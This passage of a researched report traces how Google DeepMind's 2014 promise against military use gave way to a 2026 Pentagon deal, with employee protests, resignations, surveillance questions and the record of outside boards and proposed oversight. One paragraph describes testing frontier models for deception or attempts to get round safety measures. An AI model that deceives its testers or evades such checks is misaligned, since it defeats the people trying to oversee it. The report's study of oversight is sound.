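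These agreements drew far less attention than the April 2026 agreement, but they are better evidence about the 2014 condition because the purpose of the July contract is recorded in the government's own documents. If Gemini counts as technology from DeepMind, Google was supplying it for military use by the end of 2025.

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to Turner. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which stops military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. This label is normally kept for compromised foreign firms. OpenAI agreed to a deal and said it had kept similar limits, though some analysts found large loopholes in them.

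Google was inconsistent about military work that winter. On 11 February it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after its proposal had advanced. Google cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records that mentioned an internal ethics review, and Tom's Hardware also attributes the withdrawal to that review. People at Google could evidently still refuse weapons work. But the reviewers could judge the drone contest by its stated purpose, whereas a licence for any lawful purpose would have required them to weigh the benefits and risks of uses that nobody had described to them.

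### Opposition inside Google

Turner tried for two months to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. He reasoned that Pichai would not care much if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned but needed to keep Dean, who was helping to lead Gemini. He gathered about 250 signatures, mostly from DeepMind, on a petition asking Dean to block any deal that crossed Anthropic's limits. In March he helped persuade Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the brief worried some officials, who remembered Maven and feared that Google might back out again.

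Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms. The terms would bar Google's AI from systems that attacked people unless a human controlled each engagement, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. Dean would appoint seven senior staff to review defence contracts, and Google's AI employees would receive a yearly report disclosing any case in which management overrode them. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. They passed Turner to their juniors, and he heard nothing more of substance before Google signed.

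On 27 April more than 560 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, and the number of signatories later passed 600. The employees argued that Google could not see or stop what the military did with its models on classified networks, because those networks are not connected to the public internet. Roughly two-fifths of the signatories came from DeepMind and another two-fifths from the cloud division, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. That makes about 240 people at DeepMind, or 4% of a division of 6,000, little changed from the 5% who signed the 2024 letter.

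The letter came too late in any case. Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The terms must have been nearly complete before most people at the company knew about the letter.

### What Google signed

Google has not published the agreement. Its reported terms come from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Google told reporters that it had amended an existing contract with the Pentagon.

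The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner quotes a sentence in which the parties agree that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

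IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* says this contract "bars" those uses without human oversight, which is too strong for the quoted words. Lawyers who want to forbid something usually write "shall not" or "must not", and a court would probably read "should not" as a statement of what the parties expect. Even if the sentence were binding, it would permit autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the sentence adds very little to that policy.

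"Lawful" is also a weak limit, because the government's lawyers initially decide what is lawful. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was nowhere near passing limits on military AI, and described Google's terms as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only API access. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Normally those requests go to the provider's computers, where the provider can check them for misuse. Turner guesses that Google instead installs the model on machines inside the military's sealed network. He is probably right, since the military could hardly send secret questions to Google's ordinary servers, and Google already sells a version of its cloud that runs with no connection to them. If so, the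 Pentagon has API access but Google cannot see its requests.

The Pentagon confirmed the deal on 1 May in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, issued under the name War Department, which the Trump administration prefers for the Department of Defense. The morning's press release listed seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and the department added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The department planned to put the companies' models on two grades of classified network, where they would help to "streamline data synthesis" and "augment warfighter decision-making". In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the companies to publish their contracts in full, her office announced in *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to hand over Google's classified-network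 paperwork.

### Google's case

Google defended the agreement in a public statement, saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies that support national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Washington Examiner, 2026). *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, now president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees the day after it was signed. A spokesperson also said that Google still believed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

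Hassabis gave the fullest reasons in his 2025 interview with TIME. He said the world had become much more dangerous and "we can't take for granted anymore" that democratic values would win. Since 2014, Russia had invaded Ukraine, where both sides now fight largely with drones, and China had become a serious rival in AI. A person could sincerely have opposed all military use in 2014 and concluded by 2025 that democracies needed the best AI they could get.

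There is also a case against giving companies a veto. Unlike a government, Google's chief executive cannot be voted out by the public, and a general might reasonably worry about depending on software whose maker can forbid an operation halfway through. A refusal would not have kept AI out of the Pentagon either, because xAI had already accepted similar terms. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal.

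Turner answers that Google could help democracies without agreeing to everything they asked for. After the way Anthropic had been treated, that was hard to do with this Pentagon, which was unwilling to buy on limited terms. In practice, Google had to choose between an almost unlimited agreement and none. It could have refused, as it had with the drone swarms, but at some risk, because it does far more business with the government than Anthropic does and American antitrust officials were fighting it in court. When Google's principles changed in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left the company in 2023, suspected that it feared bad treatment by the administration, though he said he had no inside information.

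These are all reasons for Google to change its mind about military work, but they are not evidence that the 2014 condition allowed it.

### The resignations

Turner left on 9 June 2026, according to his account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He did not join another AI company. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, had also resigned over the deal. He called himself a pacifist and wrote that he hoped Google's management "re-discovers its moral compass", according to People Matters.

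Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon. Axios reported that Dean said he would have more freedom to work on science outside a public company. Legg and Hassabis, who also signed the pledge, have not publicly explained how they reconcile it with the agreement. They could argue that selling a general model to an army is not support for autonomous weapons, but that argument is weaker when the seller cannot stop the army from using the model in such weapons.

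Two more people left DeepMind in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and "limited visibility" into them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She told Breese that she now thinks of that project as "building the nice face of the devil". She didn't know about Nimbus when she joined in 2023, and learned about it while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) pointed out that many researchers who had quit AI companies that year feared what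 AI might do one day, whereas Liguori objected to what her employer was already doing.

These are few people from a division of 6,000. DeepMind had recruited many employees who might be expected to mind, including idealistic engineers and Iason Gabriel, an Oxford political philosopher whom a friend urged to apply in 2017 (Baird, *'There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?'*, 2026). Some of the unhappy employees were afraid to speak, and others doubted that it would help. One told the BBC that motivated staff might leave but that there was "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers to replace them (quoted in Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). UK staff had asked Google in May to recognise two unions, one of which said the staff wanted to end American and Israeli military use of Google's AI (AFP, *Google DeepMind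 UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026).

Liguori spoke to the press despite a clause in her contract that forbade her from ever criticising Google. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce this clause against people who had left. The change may lead more former employees to speak publicly, but it probably does not allow anyone to disclose a confidential document, such as the 2014 contract.

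Google has made no comparable concession on the military work itself. It told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process and that the contracts comply with its AI Principles. Those principles no longer exclude weapons, so a weapons contract could comply with them.

### Surveillance

Google's promises about surveillance were always vaguer than its promises about weapons. In 2015, Hassabis spoke of "intelligence" use. The 2018 principles excluded surveillance that violated international norms, but governments disagree about what those norms are, and Google did not publish a list. The 2025 principles have no specific rule on surveillance.

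Most of the public controversy has been about Google's cloud business. Breese writes that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli ministries, including defence, could use Google's tools to detect faces, track objects and judge people's emotions. She adds that the defence ministry has used these tools to identify Palestinians in Gaza and elsewhere, citing the New York Times among others. The Times article, however, described Israeli soldiers using an Israeli company's software together with Google Photos, a consumer service that requires no special contract. This evidence doesn't connect DeepMind's technology to the surveillance. Nimbus also dates from two years before DeepMind took charge of Google's main models.

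Turner began his campaign because of a different customer, the US Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration agents had shot and killed two people in January 2026. The department's published inventory lists Google among the companies whose generative AI the department uses to "improve the operational efficiency" of its work. That AI is presumably Gemini, so the department is probably using DeepMind's technology. But the 2014 ban on intelligence use may not have covered immigration enforcement.

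The Pentagon agreement raises the question much more directly. Biddle's documents list military intelligence among the applications of the 2025 contracts, and "data synthesis" on a classified network fairly describes what intelligence analysts do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is part of the Department of Defense. A licence for "any lawful government purpose" would not obviously exclude the NSA, but nobody has reported whether the 2026 agreement lets it use Gemini.

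The agreement's only sentence on the subject concerns "domestic" mass surveillance, which in an American contract means surveillance of people in the United States. American law already lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages abroad without a warrant for each person. Mayrhofer, an Austrian academic, feared mass surveillance of EU citizens. He wrote that the deal made it likely that the military would use Google's AI "directly against me and mine", according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). The sentence also does not protect DeepMind's researchers in London from surveillance using the models they helped to build.

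Turner's petition to Dean had the same gap. According to a footnote, many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but the organisers had asked only for protection of Americans because they thought they were more likely to get it. Turner later regretted this. His 25-page proposal covered everyone, and it dealt with the analysis of data as well as its collection. Governments already hold, or can legally buy, far more data about people than their staff could read. A model could read all of it and pick out everyone who seems to dislike the government, possibly without collecting anything new or breaking any law written before such models existed.

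### Waived, lapsed, reinterpreted or breached?

There are four main possibilities for what became of the 2014 condition in law, and different evidence would support each.

The people entitled to enforce the condition may have waived it or agreed to change it. A signed amendment dated before Google first supplied Gemini to a military customer would prove this. Even without one, under English law a person who clearly indicates that he will not insist on a right may be unable to go back on it once the other side has relied on him. Hassabis signed the post that removed Google's ban on weapons, and told TIME that he did not feel he had compromised. He would now find it hard to get a court to stop the Pentagon deal. His conduct would not bind Legg or Suleyman if they had rights of their own, but neither has publicly objected. Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division, and Microsoft is one of the eight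 companies on the Pentagon's list.

The condition may instead have lapsed. Contracts often end on a fixed date or after some event, and natural times for this one to end would have been when the founders' earn-outs finished, in about 2021, or when DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023. A clause on duration would settle the question. TIME reported a promise that Google would "never" put the technology to military use, which suggests there was no end date, but "never" may be the magazine's word and not the contract's.

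Google's lawyers may have reinterpreted the condition so that it no longer applied. They could have decided that Gemini is the technology of Google as a whole rather than DeepMind's, or that the ban covered Google's own actions but not its customers'. An internal legal opinion would show this, especially one written around the time of the merger. Ibrahim's answer to her staff in 2024 fits this explanation well, because she spoke as though the promise had only ever covered weapons and mass surveillance.

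Google would have breached the condition only if it was still in force, it covered Gemini, and Google supplied the model for military use without the consent of whoever held the right to refuse. The supply is no longer in doubt, but establishing whether Google had that consent would require the contract and any later agreements. English law generally allows six years to sue over a broken contract, or twelve if the parties signed it as a deed, so a claim over the July 2025 agreement could begin as late as 2031 or 2037, if anyone has the right to bring one.

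A waiver, perhaps never written down, seems the most likely of the four explanations. Hassabis was best placed to complain, but he helped write the justification instead. The ban may well have been reinterpreted before any waiver, since by 2024 DeepMind was already citing a weaker rule in its answers to staff. The main evidence for a breach is that no change to the terms was announced, but companies do not usually announce amendments to contracts they have kept secret.

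Whatever the legal position, Google no longer keeps the promise Hassabis described in 2015. Turner treats this as a broken founding promise. He is right in the ordinary sense of the words, though he was not at DeepMind in 2014 and takes the terms from Hassabis and the press. TIME's interviewer reminded Hassabis that he had signed a contract in 2014 against military use and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis talked about the AI Principles, which Google wrote four years after that contract, and did not deny that the contract existed or say what had happened to it.

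## The dispute over what the failure shows

Hassabis no longer thinks the legal structure he spent years negotiating for would have made AI much safer. He now says that "safety isn't about governance structures", that a board would probably fail in a crisis, and that he can do more through his influence inside Google. Suleyman calls the talks futile. But Andreas Kirsch, the researcher who left DeepMind in October 2026, and the staff campaigning for a union think Google could drop its promises because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce them.

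### Hassabis's bet on trust

Hassabis called the spin-out talks a "trustless negotiation", an attempt to write terms that would hold even if the two sides did not trust each other. He decided to take the energy that had gone into the talks and "put it into creating real trust", as Kirsch quotes him in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

The argument for this is reasonable. A board of outsiders meets a few times a year and knows mostly what the company chooses to tell it. If a model did something alarming, the people who understood it would have to decide what to do before the board could meet. An executive trusted by the chief executive hears about problems early and can object while a product is still being planned.

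Staying also gave Hassabis influence he could not have had otherwise. If DeepMind had left in 2018, Google would still have had Google Brain, and Hassabis would have had no say in what Brain built. Instead, he took charge of both laboratories in 2023 and ran Google's main AI effort for three years.

It is hard to tell how Hassabis used that position. If he persuaded Pichai to delay a dangerous model, the public would probably never have heard about it. The best visible test is the Pentagon agreement, which Kirsch calls the "litmus test" of the bet on trust. If Hassabis opposed the agreement, he had too little influence to win on a subject he had considered important enough to raise when he sold the company. He may instead have accepted it, which would mean that his influence was no protection against his own change of mind.

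The second possibility is more likely, given how Hassabis defended military work in public. A comment under *Why I left Google DeepMind*, apparently by Turner, gives the impression that Hassabis was "on-board while convincing himself it was the right thing". It also describes Brin as on board, Page as "checked out", and Pichai as adapting to the political climate. Turner dealt directly with only some of these people, so this is informed guesswork. But if he is right about Hassabis, giving Hassabis more influence would not have changed the result.

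Personal influence also ends when the person leaves or loses the job. The founders had already lost Page as an ally in 2019. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 staff heard the news about Hassabis and Dean's departure within minutes of each other. Hassabis told them he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". Some staff wondered whether he would eventually leave altogether.

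One engineer told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people work on Gemini, and contrasted him with Brin, who was "incredibly hands-on". Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. He had also been managing thousands of people in two time zones, so one engineer's failure to see him proves little, although influence does take time and attention as well as rank.

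Suleyman's view that the talks were futile means that Google was never going to agree, but someone can believe that and still think an independent board would have been worth having. His next company, Inflection, is a better argument for Hassabis's view. It was a public benefit corporation, an American form of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and Inflection's charter did not bind them there.

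### Do outside boards fail?

Brin and Mallaby have both argued against outside boards, generally on the grounds that outsiders know too little to be useful or do damage when they try to act. The evidence for this comes from three bodies: the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health projects, an advisory council that Google set up in 2019, and the board that dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023. Brin is not neutral, since a strong outside board would reduce his and Page's control over Alphabet.

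The health panel did the most work. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, defends it in *A New model for oversight of technology companies*. He and eight other reviewers could look at anything except confidential patient data. They signed no confidentiality agreement, had their own budget, and published an annual report that DeepMind could not edit.

They used these freedoms in their first year, hiring a security firm to examine Streams, DeepMind's app for hospital doctors, from its code to the locks on the data centre. They published the firm's full report, including the handful of minor faults it found. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar examination. It told him there was no need because Microsoft knew its software was secure.

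The panel also hired lawyers to judge whether DeepMind had broken the law in handling records from the Royal Free, a London hospital. The lawyers concluded that it had not. DeepMind paid them, but Huppert thinks it did not know which lawyers the panel had chosen until afterwards. He says the panel would have published their opinion either way, while the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, was still investigating the same arrangement.

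These are good answers to the charge that outsiders are useless, but they do not fully answer Mike Bracken, who had wanted to be able to vote on the company's plans, as a non-executive director can. Huppert may be right to prefer the freedom to speak for dealing with ordinary faults, because a company selling to hospitals has to worry about its reputation. A published report would be much less useful against an owner who had decided to accept the bad publicity.

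Google showed this when it absorbed DeepMind's health business. In its 2018 report, the panel had asked how far the business could be insulated from an order by Alphabet to break its promises. Google announced the takeover five months later, and the panel ended after two and a half years because the organisation it reviewed no longer existed. According to Huppert, neither of the groups that took over the work set up anything equivalent. Bracken's proposal would not have prevented this either, since Alphabet could have dismissed him as a director.

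Huppert also admits that the reviewers' refusal to sign confidentiality agreements had a drawback, which critics of secrecy tend to overlook. DeepMind could tell them about its own affairs but not about Alphabet matters covered by such agreements, so they were free to warn the public but knew little about what the parent company was planning. Members of the 2014 board, by contrast, could hear about unpublished research, but the public did not know who they were.

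Google's 2019 council is much weaker evidence about outsiders, because it never met. Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March. Its eight members were to meet four times that year. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her, citing her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April.

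The episode did not show whether the eight members would have given good advice. Google had chosen them without its staff's agreement and given them no power to block a technology, and it could abolish the council whenever it became embarrassing. The episode does show that choosing outsiders is political. The council would have struggled to claim that it represented the public if it had no conservatives, but many of the people whose work it would review would not accept a council that included a prominent one.

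OpenAI's board is the strongest evidence against the view that outsiders only need more power. It controlled the non-profit that controlled the company, and its members owed no duty to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, three of them outsiders, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and two of the outside directors who had voted against him left the board.

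Hassabis could fairly say this is what he means by a board failing in a crisis. OpenAI's directors had the votes but lost anyway, because the company's value lay in employees who were free to leave and had a rich firm ready to hire them. Many of those employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

But the directors contributed to their own defeat. They gave almost no reasons for dismissing Altman, even to the staff, and did not prepare Microsoft for the decision. Their complaint was about his honesty, not a particular model. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a board with a clear veto refused to release one dangerous system and published its reasons, because employees might accept a six-month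 delay even if they would not accept the loss of their chief executive.

The three bodies had different defects, and more legal power would have fixed only some of them. The health panel needed protection from being abolished. The 2019 council needed members whom staff would accept, and Google needed a reason to keep it once staff objected. OpenAI's directors had legal power but needed the support of employees, and perhaps of Microsoft, to use it. A board for DeepMind would have needed all of these things, so the founders' failure to secure such a board is less surprising. These cases don't show that outsiders are incapable of judging AI, since Huppert's panel, whose reviewers had the best access, seems to have done so rather well.

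### Kirsch's answer

Kirsch set out his objection to Hassabis in a 2026 essay, *Trust is not Governance*. His record of DeepMind's governance, as quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, runs from the ethics board promised in 2014 to the Pentagon contract of 2026. It oversimplifies slightly by grouping a secret contract with the AI Principles, which Google had always been free to rewrite. But the difference helps his argument, because the limits Google could change alone lasted less than seven years and the secret contract did not visibly prevent anything.

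Anthropic is a useful comparison because it refused the same demand from the Pentagon. A reader commenting on *Why I left Google DeepMind* attributed the refusal to Anthropic's legal structure, under which independent trustees have the final say. Another replied that a determined company can always find a loophole, and that "some fairly flimsy legal structure" could not explain such a risky decision. The second reader seems closer to the truth. Anthropic's trustees can appoint a majority of its directors, but nobody has reported that they intervened, and the company's executives themselves refused in public.

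That partly supports Hassabis, because the character of the people in charge mattered. But Anthropic's leaders could refuse because no parent company could overrule them. Hassabis ran a division of Google, so Pichai could still have signed even if Hassabis had felt exactly as they did. A company's structure determines whose character matters, and after 2014 the character of DeepMind's founders no longer mattered most.

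Workers who want a union are trying to change this. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described their campaign as a bid to form the first union at a laboratory building the most advanced AI. According to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, 98% voted in favour. Their demands include an end to military use of Google's AI, the return of the abandoned weapons pledge and an independent ethics body. Kirsch and the campaigners also want protection for whistleblowers and employees' right to refuse work on moral grounds.

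Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. A person familiar with the talks told Nolan that the two sides have already disagreed about which employees the union would represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

If the talks fail, the unions can ask a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to order recognition. An order would require Google to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays. It would not require bargaining over weapons or an ethics body, although Google could choose to discuss them.

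British strike law creates a similar difficulty. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal barred the union from doing so because a political objection to the broadcast was not a dispute about the terms of anyone's employment. Lord Denning added that it might have become one if the union had first asked the BBC for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. The right to refuse may therefore be the campaigners' most useful demand legally, because they can ask for it as a term of employment, while they could not so easily strike over the Pentagon contract itself.

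The right to refuse would work better for some projects than for others. An engineer could refuse to help a drone recognise vehicles. But an engineer who makes Gemini better at reasoning also improves the version that the Pentagon uses, and can avoid contributing only by not working on Gemini at all. Google could also give the refused work to somebody else, so refusals would affect it only if they came from many people, or from a few who were very hard to replace.

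Whistleblower protection addresses a different problem, the secrecy of the terms. British law already protects workers who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, dangers to health and failures to meet a legal obligation. A lawful sale to an army is none of these, though a breach of the 2014 contract might count as a failure to meet a legal obligation. Even then, an employee who told a newspaper would have to meet stricter conditions than one who told the employer or a regulator, and without a clearer rule few would risk their careers on meeting them.

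The history of outside boards also gives the campaigners some reason for caution. Employees forced Google to drop its 2019 council and reversed the decision of OpenAI's directors. Staff can support an independent body or destroy it, depending on whether they like what it does. At DeepMind, about one in 25 employees signed letters about military work. An ethics body that relied on staff to defend it would be in trouble if it tried to delay a model that most of them were proud of and had worked long hours to finish.

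### Oversight in 2026

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, studies the risks of AGI, which worried DeepMind's founders, and recommends precautions. It works with an internal committee that reviews research and products. The council is knowledgeable, since Legg was writing about these risks before DeepMind existed. But he is a Google employee, and the council has no announced power to impose the measures it recommends. Under the company's safety framework, an internal governance body decides whether the precautions for a model with dangerous abilities are good enough for release.

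In August 2026 Google decided to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) says Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal saw the internal email about the move. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect the people who use them. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

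Separating testers from the people whose models they test has some merit, and banks separate risk officers from traders for the same reason. But global affairs has its own interest in the results, because its job is to persuade governments that Google can be trusted. Its president, Kent Walker, had also defended the Pentagon contract to staff that April. The move would reduce the pressure on testers to meet a release date but increase the pressure to avoid an embarrassing finding. If they also can no longer see unfinished models, they will find problems later, when fixing them costs more.

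Hassabis wants a much more independent check for the industry. In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. The new body would have independent experts on its board and would probably get most of its money from AI companies. It would set benchmarks to decide which models were advanced enough to need testing, then test those models for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety measures.

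At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary.

Hassabis's support for a national standard is odd, given that he says safety is not about governance structures. He could answer that a board at DeepMind would have restrained only one company, whereas a national standard would also apply to its rivals. That is a serious argument, particularly from someone who once hoped for a single careful project and now describes an "extremely intense" race. But he would still be conceding most of Kirsch's point, because the standards body would not rely on trusting the people who run the laboratories.

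Critics quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* thought the proposal too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. This is slightly unfair, since a failed model would eventually be kept off the American market. Eli Tyre pointed to a larger gap, that a company might build a powerful model, use it only internally to speed up its own research, and never submit it for a pre-release test. If Hodson's source was right, the 2014 agreement was stricter on this point, because the board's control of AGI did not depend on a release.

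Google may have outside auditors sooner. On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Google and five other companies had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

| Body | Independence from Google | Publicity | Power to stop a release |
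|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board, 2014 | Partial: founders, Google executives and outsiders | Google never published the members or any findings | Reported control of future AGI; no known power over other products |
| AGI Safety Council | None: an internal body | Its leader is public, but its advice generally is not | None announced; it makes recommendations |
| Responsibility team | None: part of global affairs since the reorganisation | Google decides what to publish | None known |
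| Proposed standards body | Substantial, though the industry would provide most of the money | Hassabis does not say whether it would publish test results | None at first; later, a model that failed could not be deployed in the US |
| Auditors under the accord | Outside firms, but Google hires them | No publication rules announced | None announced |

On paper, the 2014 board had more power over AGI than anything that now oversees Google DeepMind. As far as anyone knows, it did less than Huppert's unpaid reviewers, who had no power. The auditors will at least have a defined job and a contract, and the accord makes their existence public, which should make it harder for Google to let them quietly stop meeting. What they will check is less settled, because the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, after Google's 31 December deadline for hiring its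 auditor.
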